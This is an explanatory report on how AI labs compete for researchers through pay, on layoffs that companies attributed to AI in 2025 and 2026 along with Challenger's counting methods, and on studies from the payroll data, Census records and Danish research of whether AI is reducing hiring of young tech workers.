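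Candidates are scarce because nobody can practice a multibillion-dollar training run at a university, and the few companies that can afford one need only a limited number of people to run it. Companies can't quickly add candidates by spending more, because newcomers need access to the same expensive machines to learn.

Secrecy makes AI researchers even more valuable. AI labs used to publish many of their methods, but in 2025 DeepMind introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some generative AI papers, according to the Financial Times. Hiring someone from a rival lab may therefore be the fastest way to learn what worked there and which expensive ideas failed. Employees may not take confidential documents or trade secrets, but they keep their experience, and California generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from joining a competitor.

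Pay in China is a rough test of Rosen's account. Chinese labs have far less computing power, so under his account they should pay less for the same skill. China's leading AI companies also compete for a small number of experienced people, and more than 100 senior staff left the big internet firms in the past year. But top packages there reach only about 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Deitke's yearly average is 22 times as much. American labs also pay in shares that have risen sharply, which could explain part of the gap.

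### Whether one researcher is worth it

A lab can rarely tell who made a training run 1% more efficient, though the arithmetic above assumes it can. Big teams build large models, and a lab can't run the same multibillion-dollar project twice, once with a particular researcher and once without. Thirteen of AlphaFold2's 29 authors, for example, have since left DeepMind, and no one can say exactly how much each of them contributed to the model's success.

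Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures. Because the company is worth trillions of dollars, the fall wiped out more than $100 billion, far more than any researcher's pay. That amount probably doesn't measure the value of the two researchers' future work, since investors may have taken the exits as a sign that insiders had lost confidence in Google, and other news could have moved the shares as well.

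Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, replied that it had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab. In *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*, Albergotti (2026) took Google's side, arguing that such departures hurt its public relations more than its research. On this view, the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from ten brilliant new graduates than from one executive with a famous discovery. That is a good argument against paying for past fame, but it doesn't show that everyone on a large team is replaceable. Someone who knows why the last training run failed may matter more to the next run than a more talented newcomer.

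When value is this hard to measure, the highest bidder is likely to pay too much. Suppose a researcher is worth $100 million, and five labs estimate the value at $60 million, $80 million, $100 million, $120 million and $140 million. The estimates average $100 million, but the lab with the highest one wins. It has to outbid the lab that would pay up to $120 million, so it loses at least $20 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful bidder avoids it by offering less than its estimate, which is difficult for a company that thinks it is falling behind.

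Meta's results so far are consistent with some overpayment but don't prove it. Muse Spark, the first model from the new unit, appeared in April 2026. In Meta's own tests, it was competitive with the leading models on many tasks but did not surpass them overall (Kahn 2026). Catching up may still have been worth billions to Meta. Nobody knows how Muse Spark would have turned out with cheaper researchers, or how much of the improvement came from the additional computing power Meta bought at the same time.

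Overpaying staff is also a fairly cheap mistake for these companies. If Meta had paid Deitke twice what the work was worth, it would lose about $31 million a year. Wasting 1% of a $10 billion training budget would cost about three times as much. A company can therefore pay some individuals too much and still be right to spend heavily on researchers in general.

### AI that designs experiments

AI models have become good at part of the researchers' job, which is a newer reason to doubt that these prices will last. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of the 24 recruited experts. AI models' efficiency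 on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Labs pay senior researchers largely to choose experiments well, so this could lower their pay. Suppose again that a researcher can make a $10 billion budget 1% more efficient, but AI alone can now make it 0.8% more efficient. If the researcher would have found all of the AI's improvements too, the researcher adds only 0.2 percentage points, worth $20 million instead of $100 million. If the AI can find everything the researcher would, the researcher adds nothing, however large the budget is.

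But the price could also go up. If the same researcher, directing many AI agents, can achieve a 2% improvement where the agents alone achieve 0.8%, the researcher adds $120 million, more than before. Larger budgets could also raise the price, since even an advantage of 0.2 points is worth $200 million on a budget of $100 billion.

Which effect is stronger depends on how much of a star researcher's work resembles the tasks in *TasteVal*. Those tasks were fairly self-contained, and the 24 experts were not necessarily people Meta would offer $250 million. A senior researcher at a frontier lab also decides which questions deserve a large share of the computing budget, persuades colleagues and recognizes when a result is too good to be true. An AI model can't easily supply a rival's unpublished know-how either, so the part of a researcher's pay that comes from such knowledge should last longer.

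The labs were still bidding in autumn 2026, and some were competing for people to automate research. OpenAI reportedly hired Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, in July to lead its work on AI that improves itself. But current pay mostly reflects what companies expected when they made the offers. A lab that expects AI to take over much of research within a few years has good reason to pay heavily for the next 12 months and avoid long commitments. A package like Deitke's, with up to 40% of the money in the first of four years, would suit such a lab. Most likely, pay for designing routine experiments will fall, while a smaller number of people who direct large amounts of computing will remain very highly paid.

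### How many people are in the top group

Zeki Data's count is a useful upper limit on the number of researchers frontier labs compete over. It covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies worldwide, and leaves out managers, executives, interns and nontechnical staff. It relies on public information, so the real number in these roles may be higher. But many of the people counted have never had a central role in a large training run, and most presumably earn far less than Deitke.

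Nobody publishes a count of the people who have had such a role. If each of the ten companies employs 50 to 200 of them, the total is 500 to 2,000. The figures of 50 and 200 are guesses, and the total also depends on what counts as a central role, so the true number could easily be 250 or 4,000.

The group with packages worth $100 million or more is even smaller, probably in the dozens. The press has named only a handful of people, though most pay agreements are private. One hundred packages like Deitke's would cost $6.25 billion a year, slightly more than all of OpenAI's stock pay in 2025, so several hundred would be hard to hide from investors.

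All these groups are small next to the layoffs. Zeki's worldwide count of 20,900 people is only about two and a half times the 8,000 jobs Meta cut in spring 2026. The groups are also a small part of the market for AI skills, since many more people build or install AI systems for ordinary tech salaries.

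## 2025 to spring 2026: companies name AI as a reason for layoffs

In February 2025 Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, cut about 1,750 jobs and said it was prioritizing investment in AI. Few large employers mentioned AI when they cut jobs at that time. By spring 2026 it was the most common reason they gave, and in May alone Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 AI-attributed layoffs in all industries, according to Blumenfeld. The label means that the employer named AI as a reason for the cut. It doesn't show that AI took over the work, and companies have used it for quite different decisions.

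### What the companies said

The Workday and Block figures below come from Wong's Los Angeles Times story, *Hundreds of applications, no jobs and AI replacements*. The Salesforce, Atlassian and Oracle figures come from a Financial Times article that The Irish Times (2026) reprinted.

| Company | Date | Jobs cut | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | February 2025 | About 1,750 (8.5% of staff) | Priority for investment in AI |
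| Salesforce | September 2025 | 4,000 in customer support | AI, at least in part |
| Block | February 2026 | 4,000 (about half of staff) | Small teams with AI tools can do more |
| Atlassian | March 2026 | 1,600 | To "self-fund further investment in AI" |
| Meta | April 2026 | About 8,000 (10% of staff) | Efficiency, and to offset "other investments" |
| Oracle | 2026 | 21,000 | More investment in AI |

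At Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, co-founder Jack Dorsey said that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". The financial technology industry then announced 5,731 job cuts in May, and most of the announcements cited AI. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, also lists Snap, the owner of Snapchat, among the companies that blamed AI for large layoffs in 2026.

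After more than a decade at Oracle, a strategist whom the Financial Times called Lindsay learned of the layoff by email. Lindsay said the company had pressed staff to use AI and that "they were using us to train something" that would replace staff. Oracle did not respond to the newspaper.

Meta's memo was vaguer than Block's post. Janelle Gale, the head of personnel, wrote that the cut would help Meta run more efficiently and "allow us to offset the other investments we're making", as Ruwitch reported. That sentence doesn't mention AI, though most of the new money was plainly going to AI. Two days before the layoffs, Gale told staff that 7,000 people would move to new AI groups in a "flatter" company with "smaller teams", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). That was almost as many people as Meta was laying off.

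The company had plenty of money when it decided this. In its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported that revenue had risen 33% in a year and operating profit 30%, to $22.9 billion. It had 77,986 employees at the end of March, 1% more than a year earlier. Many of the software companies that cited AI were in a weaker position, because investors had sold their shares heavily earlier in the year for fear that AI would hurt their businesses.

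### Four meanings of "because of AI"

A company that blames AI for a layoff may mean that AI now does the work, that AI lets fewer people do it, or that the company wants to spend the salary money on chips and data centers. It may also be attributing an ordinary cut to AI because that is a fashionable explanation.

If AI has replaced the people a company laid off, the company should be able to show that it completes as many tasks as before without shifting the work to contractors or overseas staff. Salesforce's cut in customer support is the best candidate in the table, because a company can count the support queries its software resolves without human help. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Financial Times that boards were ordering managers to automate large parts of customer service. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, made the broader claim that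 AI was doing "30% to 50% of the work" at the company, which is hard to test without knowing how he measured work.

Companies that announce AI layoffs often say only that they expect AI to cover the work, according to Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School. "Hadn't done it. They're just hoping," he told Fortune (2026). The Swedish payments company Klarna slowed its AI-driven job cuts in 2025 after concluding that it had gone too far, according to HR Dive. Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, with the jobs "returning offshore or at lower wages", according to Human Resources Director's *Is California a preview of what AI does* (2026). If a company rehires for the same tasks within a year or two, AI was probably not doing them.

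Block's explanation was that AI lets fewer people do the work. This is a more modest claim about the technology, since people still do the work, but needing fewer of them can eliminate just as many jobs. There are believable small-scale examples. According to Constantz (2024), in *Over 4,000 workers have lost their jobs to AI since May*, Bob Toohey, the head of personnel at the insurer Allstate, said in 2024 that preparing a training course had once taken three weeks and could now take less than a day. But it is a big step from speeding up one task to doing without half a company's staff.

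Revenue per employee is poor evidence here. A company with $10 billion of revenue and 10,000 employees brings in $1 million per employee. If it lays off half of them, the figure immediately doubles, before anyone has become more productive. Better evidence would be that a year later the company still releases as many products, without more faults or longer hours for the remaining employees. It was too early to know this about Block when Dorsey made the claim.

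The spending explanation fits Workday, Atlassian and Meta, and apparently Oracle. A company could lay people off to pay for chips even if AI had not saved its staff any time. If that is the reason, its accounts should show AI spending going up while total costs stay the same or rise. Roger Lee of Layoffs.fyi takes this view, telling Wong that cutting staff helps companies offset the billions they are spending on AI.

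Some of these layoffs may be what critics call "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Signs of this would be weak results in the part of the business that lost the jobs, or cuts to jobs that current AI can't do. In January 2026, Meta cut about 1,000 people from its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, as it moved money to AI devices. The division lost $4.0 billion on revenue of $402 million in the first quarter of 2026, and losses like that are reason enough for a layoff. Autodesk, which makes design software, said it was redirecting investment to AI when it cut 1,000 jobs that month, but most of the jobs were in sales. Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed to the tendency of companies to hire less as they and their products mature. Earlier over-hiring is another cause.

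Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks many companies mention AI to "impress" investors. But the Financial Times found that fewer than half of the past year's AI-related job cut announcements were followed by a higher share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. The announcements may not have caused this, because many of the companies were already struggling, and a few, including Block and Cisco, saw their shares rise sharply. Executives may still have been trying to impress investors and expected a better reaction.

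None of these explanations covers jobs lost because AI took a company's customers. Constantz mentions Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Both cut staff after AI products undercut their businesses. These layoffs didn't require AI to do the employees' work, because customers had stopped needing it.

### Can 8,000 salaries pay for data centers?

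The spending explanation is easiest to test at Meta, which publishes most of the necessary figures but not the full cost of an employee. Its stock pay came to $6.03 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $77,000 per employee, which is $309,000 a year before salary, bonus and benefits. Packages like Matt Deitke's raise that average, and the people Meta laid off probably received less. A total cost of $500,000 a year per employee is therefore a reasonable assumption, and the table also shows results for much lower and higher figures.

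As of late April, Meta planned capital spending of $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026, mostly on data centers and their equipment. The percentages are based on the midpoint, $135 billion.

| Assumed yearly cost per employee | 8,000 layoffs | Share of capital spending | With the 6,000 unfilled roles | Share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.8% | $4.2 billion | 3.1% |
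| $500,000 | $4.0 billion | 3.0% | $7.0 billion | 5.2% |
| $700,000 | $5.6 billion | 4.1% | $9.8 billion | 7.3% |

If each laid-off employee cost Meta $500,000 a year, the annual savings from the layoffs would cover about 11 days of its capital spending. Six days after confirming the layoffs, Meta raised its planned capital spending by $10 billion, mainly because it expected to pay more for components. That increase was two and a half times the annual savings. On the same assumption, laying off every employee would save $39 billion a year, less than a third of planned capital spending.

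But this comparison makes the saving look too small, because salaries recur every year and a building or a chip is a one-time purchase. Accountants spread the cost of these purchases over the years they are in use, and each year's share is called depreciation. Meta's depreciation and amortization rose from $3.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $6.0 billion a year later, an annualized increase of $8.4 billion. A payroll saving of $4 billion would cancel nearly half of that increase. So "offset" was a fair word for the effect on Meta's profit, though the saving is far smaller than the cost of the data centers.

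Meta also left its forecast of total expenses for 2026 unchanged, at $162 billion to $169 billion, when it reported its results after announcing the layoffs. This is consistent with Meta spending the savings elsewhere, although severance would reduce the first year's savings and the earlier forecast may already have included the layoffs.

Meta's cash was under pressure by autumn. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter and that free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell to minus $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year before. The layoffs would have saved roughly $1 billion in a quarter. Costs rose by $20.9 billion from a year earlier in the same three months, according to the third-quarter results from Meta (2026). Nearly half of the increase was a legal settlement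 over teenagers' mental health, which cost about as much as two and a half years of the assumed payroll savings.

### How Challenger counts AI-attributed layoffs

Challenger takes the reasons for job cuts from companies' public statements and from government filings, and it doesn't investigate whether those reasons are true. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. When Constantz described the category in early 2024, it included jobs whose tasks AI had replaced and jobs that companies had cut to free money for hiring people with AI experience.

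The firm also seems to file each cut under a single reason. The reasons that HR Dive lists for the first half of 2025 add up to about 730,000 cuts, just under the total of 744,308, so few jobs were probably counted twice. If so, someone has to choose one reason when a company names several, and that choice can change the AI total. AI accounted for 26% of the cuts announced in April 2026, or about 21,700. Meta's 8,000 layoffs would be more than a third of that figure if Challenger put them all under AI, and none of it if the firm read Gale's memo as ordinary cost-cutting.

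The early figures look especially unreliable. For the first half of 2025, Challenger attributed only 75 job cuts to AI, although Workday alone had cut 1,750 jobs that February and said it was investing in AI. Challenger listed about 20,000 other cuts under the vaguer heading "technological update", and Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that some of them were really about AI. The full-year total attributed to AI was 54,836, so virtually all of it came in the second half. AI did not improve enough in a few months to explain that jump, so much of it must reflect what companies chose to say and how Challenger classified it.

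Companies' reasons for linking layoffs to AI, or for avoiding the subject, had also changed. In 2024 Andy Challenger believed the tally was "certainly undercounting", since any company that connected AI with job cuts got weeks of bad headlines. IBM had gotten such headlines in 2023 after its chief executive talked about pausing hiring for jobs AI might soon do. Two years later, software companies under pressure from investors had a reason to sound as if they were using AI aggressively. The tally may well have been too low at first and too high later.

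The table gives the 2026 figures for all industries. They come from Challenger's reports and two Human Resources Director articles, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) and *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Some figures are the difference between two cumulative totals.

| 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 49,135 | 300,749 | 16% |
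| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI-attributed cuts were up 160% from the first 11 months of 2025, while all announced cuts were down 41%. Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts since 2023 has reached 214,218. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has a somewhat higher count. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts it at 208,000 by the end of October. Challenger's count was about 193,000 at that point.

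The 142,393 cuts include jobs outside tech, so they can't be treated as a share of the 178,450 cuts that technology companies announced. Consumer goods companies and insurers accounted for many of the cuts attributed to AI in November. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble named AI among the reasons for its planned cuts through 2030. Employers in Ohio announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were at Procter & Gamble and Challenger filed them under AI, one company's four-year plan accounted for most of the cuts attributed to AI in November.

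This total depends so heavily on a few announcements that it is a poor measure of how fast AI is changing work. AI-attributed cuts fell by 97% between May and October, but that does not mean AI became less capable. Market and economic conditions also overtook AI as the most common reason for the year's cuts, accounting for 130,531 through October, compared with 121,401 for AI.

### The critics and the labor data

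Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, told the publication Human Resources Director that there were stories of AI replacing workers en masse but "we are not seeing that in the labor data". In July 2026, new claims for US unemployment benefits fell to their lowest weekly level since 1969. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, said in January that output per worker should be growing faster if companies were automating large numbers of jobs, and it wasn't. The Public Policy Institute of California found "no strong evidence" that AI was behind the state's job slowdown.

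These are good arguments that AI isn't replacing workers on a large scale, but they don't show whether Block or Salesforce told the truth. Even if every announcement were accurate, national figures for unemployment claims or productivity would hardly move. Challenger's 2026 total averages about 13,000 AI-attributed cuts a month, less than 1% of the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a normal month.

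Andy Challenger responded to the doubters in April by saying that, whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced, as CBS News (2026) reported. In March he had said companies were moving budgets to AI "at the expense of jobs", according to Search Engine Journal (2026). Whether AI took the job or only its budget may make little practical difference to the person laid off, but it matters for predicting whether companies will hire again. A company that cut staff to pay for data centers might do so once it finishes building or its investors lose patience, whereas one whose software does the work has no reason to.

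Lisa Simon, the chief economist at Revelio Labs, doubts the big layoff announcements but still thinks AI is reducing the number of jobs. She thinks people can do a little more with AI's help, so companies have been able to hire less. A tally of announced layoffs doesn't include this reduced hiring, and Goldman's count also misses hiring freezes, jobs that are never advertised and teams that shrink as people leave.

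### Making employers disclose AI's role

Several governments have tried to get better information by asking employers directly. In March 2025, New York became the first state to do so when it added a question to its WARN form asking whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for the job cuts. Employers that answer yes must name the technology, such as AI or robots.

This method has one advantage over Challenger's, because a company has less to gain from boasting on a government form than in a message to investors. But the question covers only some of what "because of AI" can mean. A company that lays people off to pay for data centers could truthfully answer no, since automation did not eliminate the jobs. WARN notices also cover only a small fraction of layoffs and none of the jobs that companies decide not to fill.

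In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would go further. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on the jobs they had cut or left unfilled because of AI, and on the people they had hired or retrained because of it. Counting unfilled jobs would close the largest gap in the existing tallies. The bill would still rely on employers to decide what AI had caused, and a company with 6,000 unfilled roles could reasonably attribute very different numbers of them to AI.

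On May 21, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to study how AI was affecting jobs and gave the labor agency 180 days, until mid-November, to recommend changes to the state's WARN law. Elena Baca, an employment lawyer in Los Angeles, thought the review could lead to earlier notices and more detailed disclosure of AI's part in a layoff. The order also called for a public dashboard on AI and employment. The trade publication Human Resources Director reports that employers would have to describe technology's role in their staffing decisions twice a year through 2027, but also says that the order had no immediate effect on employers and created no enforceable rights.

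A separate California bill, SB 947, which supporters call the "No Robo Bosses" Act, was moving through the legislature in mid-2026. It would restrict employers' use of automated systems to make certain decisions about workers, and would let workers obtain 12 months of their own data from those systems. The data might help someone whom an algorithm selected for dismissal, but the bill wouldn't require a company to say whether AI was the reason it needed fewer people. Connecticut and Illinois had also advanced bills on AI and the workforce by then, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What the Challenger Data Actually Establishes About AI Displacement* (2026).

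## August 2025 to late 2026: research on whether AI reduces tech hiring

Employers' statements don't reliably show how many jobs AI has eliminated, so economists use employment records instead. They compare AI-exposed occupations, in which AI could do or speed up many of the tasks, with occupations in which it could do little, and check whether employment in the exposed ones has fallen relative to the others since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The gap is clearest among workers in their early twenties, who are not the subject of most layoff stories.

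### The payroll study

The most widely discussed result comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Their main sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25, all at companies that used ADP throughout the study period.

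To measure exposure, they used an index that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. It splits each occupation into tasks and rates whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need additional software. If a job had ten equal tasks, and AI could speed up four of them this much alone and two more with extra software, the job would score (4 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5. The economists ranked occupations by score and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and stock clerks are in the second-least exposed. The index measures what AI could do in principle, not how much people use it at work.

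The study has had three headline figures, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Version | Data through | Relative decline, ages 22 to 25 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Comparison within companies |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Comparison within companies |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison of employment totals |

A relative decline measures how one group changed compared with another, so it doesn't show how many jobs disappeared. In the next table, three imaginary regions each start with 1,000 young workers in jobs exposed to AI and 1,000 in other jobs.

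| Region | Exposed jobs afterwards | Other jobs afterwards | Relative decline | Exposed jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 | 1,000 | 19% | 190 |
| B | 890 | 1,100 | 19% | 110 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,235 | 19% | 0 |

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in the August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three-fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (1 − 0.89/1.10). More than half of that shortfall is a fall in employment, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

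The economists compared exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same company in the same month to remove the effects of downturns that hit some companies harder than others. Suppose banks employ mostly exposed young workers, hospitals employ mostly unexposed ones, and banks cut hiring for all jobs because the economy is weak. A simple comparison would show exposed jobs falling behind, though AI had nothing to do with it. In the comparison within companies, a bank that cuts every kind of job by 10% adds nothing to the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs.

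By August 2026 they had stopped using this version as their headline. They had improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in some of the missing titles, which affect about 30% of the sample. The simple comparison hardly changed. The within-company estimates were sensitive to such choices but still point to a decline among the youngest workers, with varying precision. The 19% figure is therefore more stable than the earlier ones, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. On the same simple measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points, not six.

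By September 2025, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% in absolute terms from its late-2022 peak. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll results monthly, still showed large declines for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest.

Across all ages, the study found no sign of mass job losses. Total employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%.

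The decline among young workers, including developers, came from companies hiring fewer of them, not from pushing them out faster. Young people in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs for any reason, and their departure rate fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations.

The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether users in each occupation hand whole tasks to its Claude models or work through the tasks with them. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation above average in handing over whole tasks. The gap was about 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point for workers over 40, whose employment grew slightly faster where people mostly worked with the AI. This difference by age would be hard to explain if AI had nothing to do with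 the decline.

### Objections to the payroll study

The timing of the decline fits poorly with an AI explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), pointed out that almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. For AI to be the cause, companies would have had to decide within about six months of ChatGPT's release that they needed fewer beginners. AI systems in 2023 solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a common test of software engineering, compared with 71.7% a year later. Some employers may have stopped hiring because they expected better AI, but this is unlikely to explain half of the decline.

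The Stanford economists partly conceded the point. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that the gap within companies becomes notable only in 2024, and that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier decline. An effect of AI is more believable from 2024, but their reply depends on the within-company estimates, which later proved sensitive to how the data were prepared.

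Among young workers, the jobs most exposed to AI have fallen further than they rose during the pandemic, relative to the least exposed jobs. This counts against a related objection, that exposed jobs boomed and then returned to normal. The most exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and have since fallen about 17 points below their position before the boom.

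Higher interest rates also discouraged hiring from 2022. The economists replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity changed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss much of the effect of higher rates on software companies.

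The researchers tested whether over-hiring by tech companies explains the result by leaving out technology companies and, separately, all computer occupations. The gap barely changed. They cited the same test in response to the argument that the cause was Section 174, the tax rule that made software developers more expensive. The test is good evidence that something has happened to young workers outside tech too, but it reveals little about young developers at tech companies, because it removes them from the data. Over-hiring and the tax rule could still account for much of the decline in their employment. Brynjolfsson told Big Think that separating AI's effect from over-hiring and other factors was what the researchers were "doing now".

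Education is a more serious problem for the study. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 18-point gap shrank to 9. The gap may have shrunk because the pandemic damaged students' education or disrupted the job market for graduates. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, in which case this adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to test because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

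Young people also struggle to find work whenever companies hire little. The share of new college graduates with a job has fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023, according to the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*. A companion St. Louis Fed analysis, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), concluded that the overall drop in job openings explained more of young workers' troubles through December 2025 than demand for AI-related jobs did, though AI had a meaningful effect on new graduates.

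Earlier recessions support this view. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied today's exposure scores to old government employment records. They calculated how far young workers in exposed industries fell behind, minus the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44. The gap was about 15% after the 2001 recession, 18% after the 2008 recession and 16% in the recent period. Generative AI can't have caused the first two gaps. But in both earlier periods, about 7% of older workers in exposed industries also lost their jobs, whereas recently their employment has held up or grown slightly.

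The payroll sample also has a larger share of big companies and of workers in exposed jobs than the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. This is a good reason not to apply the 19% figure to the whole economy.

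However, the two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, which include most tech companies. The gap there was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Employment of the most exposed young workers also fell most in the West, by about 21%, compared with 7% in the South. The study's figures are therefore probably more accurate for Silicon Valley than for the nation.

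### Government records and companies that adopt AI

In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used government records that link employers with their workers to compare industries, rather than occupations, that were more and less exposed to AI in each state. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the most exposed fifth in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but stayed stable in less exposed industries. The decline again came mainly from reduced hiring. Interest rates and other monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

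Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the problem remained, because the same rate in a smaller workforce means fewer hires. A company with 100 young employees that hires 30 a year has a hiring rate of 30%. If it shrinks to 88 young employees and hires 26, the rate is almost 30% again, but that is four fewer hires a year.

The drop in hiring came right after ChatGPT's release, so the timing objection to the payroll study also applies to Tucker's result. Tucker also found some signs of earlier changes around the start of the pandemic. Still, the paper is important support for the payroll study because it doesn't depend on which companies use ADP.

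Exposure scores don't show whether a given employer uses AI, so Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used US résumés and job postings to study companies that had adopted generative AI. Meng and Chen note in their review of the evidence that junior hiring slowed at those companies. This approach tests the effect of AI use more directly, but companies choose whether to adopt AI. Those that already planned to employ fewer juniors may be more likely to buy AI tools, in which case the comparison would overstate AI's effect on hiring.

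Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) reported that AI had minimal effects on the earnings and hours of entry-level workers in Denmark. Their 2026 follow-up compared workplaces that encourage staff to use AI with workplaces that don't. Early-career employment had declined in Denmark too, but the decline was not concentrated in the workplaces that encouraged AI.

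According to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, the Danish estimates are precise enough to rule out a fall of more than 0.33 percentage points in early-career workers' share of staff, which was about 8%. Under Meng and Chen's assumptions, at most about a third of the working time that AI saved can have turned into lost jobs for young people.

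This may not apply to California, because Danish labor institutions are different and Danish employers may use AI differently. The comparison would also miss any effect common to all workplaces, such as employers everywhere hiring fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve.

### Why a small sample can miss a real effect

Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, had also looked for an effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. In *Tracking Employment in AI-Exposed Jobs* (2025), Chandar found little overall difference between more and less exposed occupations. When Meng and Chen ran a similar comparison with data through early 2025, employment in the most exposed quarter of occupations had grown 0.6% more than in the least exposed quarter, with a margin of error from about −5% to +6%.

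This doesn't contradict the payroll study, which also found only small differences when it included workers of all ages. Chandar warned that the survey has too few young workers to reveal much about them. It covers 44,000 to 51,000 employed people a month, of all ages and in all occupations, which is about a sixth of the number of 22- to 25-year-olds alone in the payroll data.

Chance matters more in a small sample. If a survey finds 1,000 young people in exposed jobs, luck alone could easily make that count 6% too high or too low, compared with 0.6% for a count of 100,000. A true decline of 5% would be hard to distinguish from chance in the smaller sample but obvious in the larger one. Economists need both sources because even a large sample can mislead if its companies don't represent the wider economy.

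Meng and Chen calculated how large an effect the household survey could reliably detect. They estimated a relative decline of about 2% for 22- to 25-year-olds between November 2022 and June 2025, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. The true decline would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or roughly 11%, for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A true decline of 8% would go undetected about half the time, so the 2% estimate is weak evidence that there was no decline.

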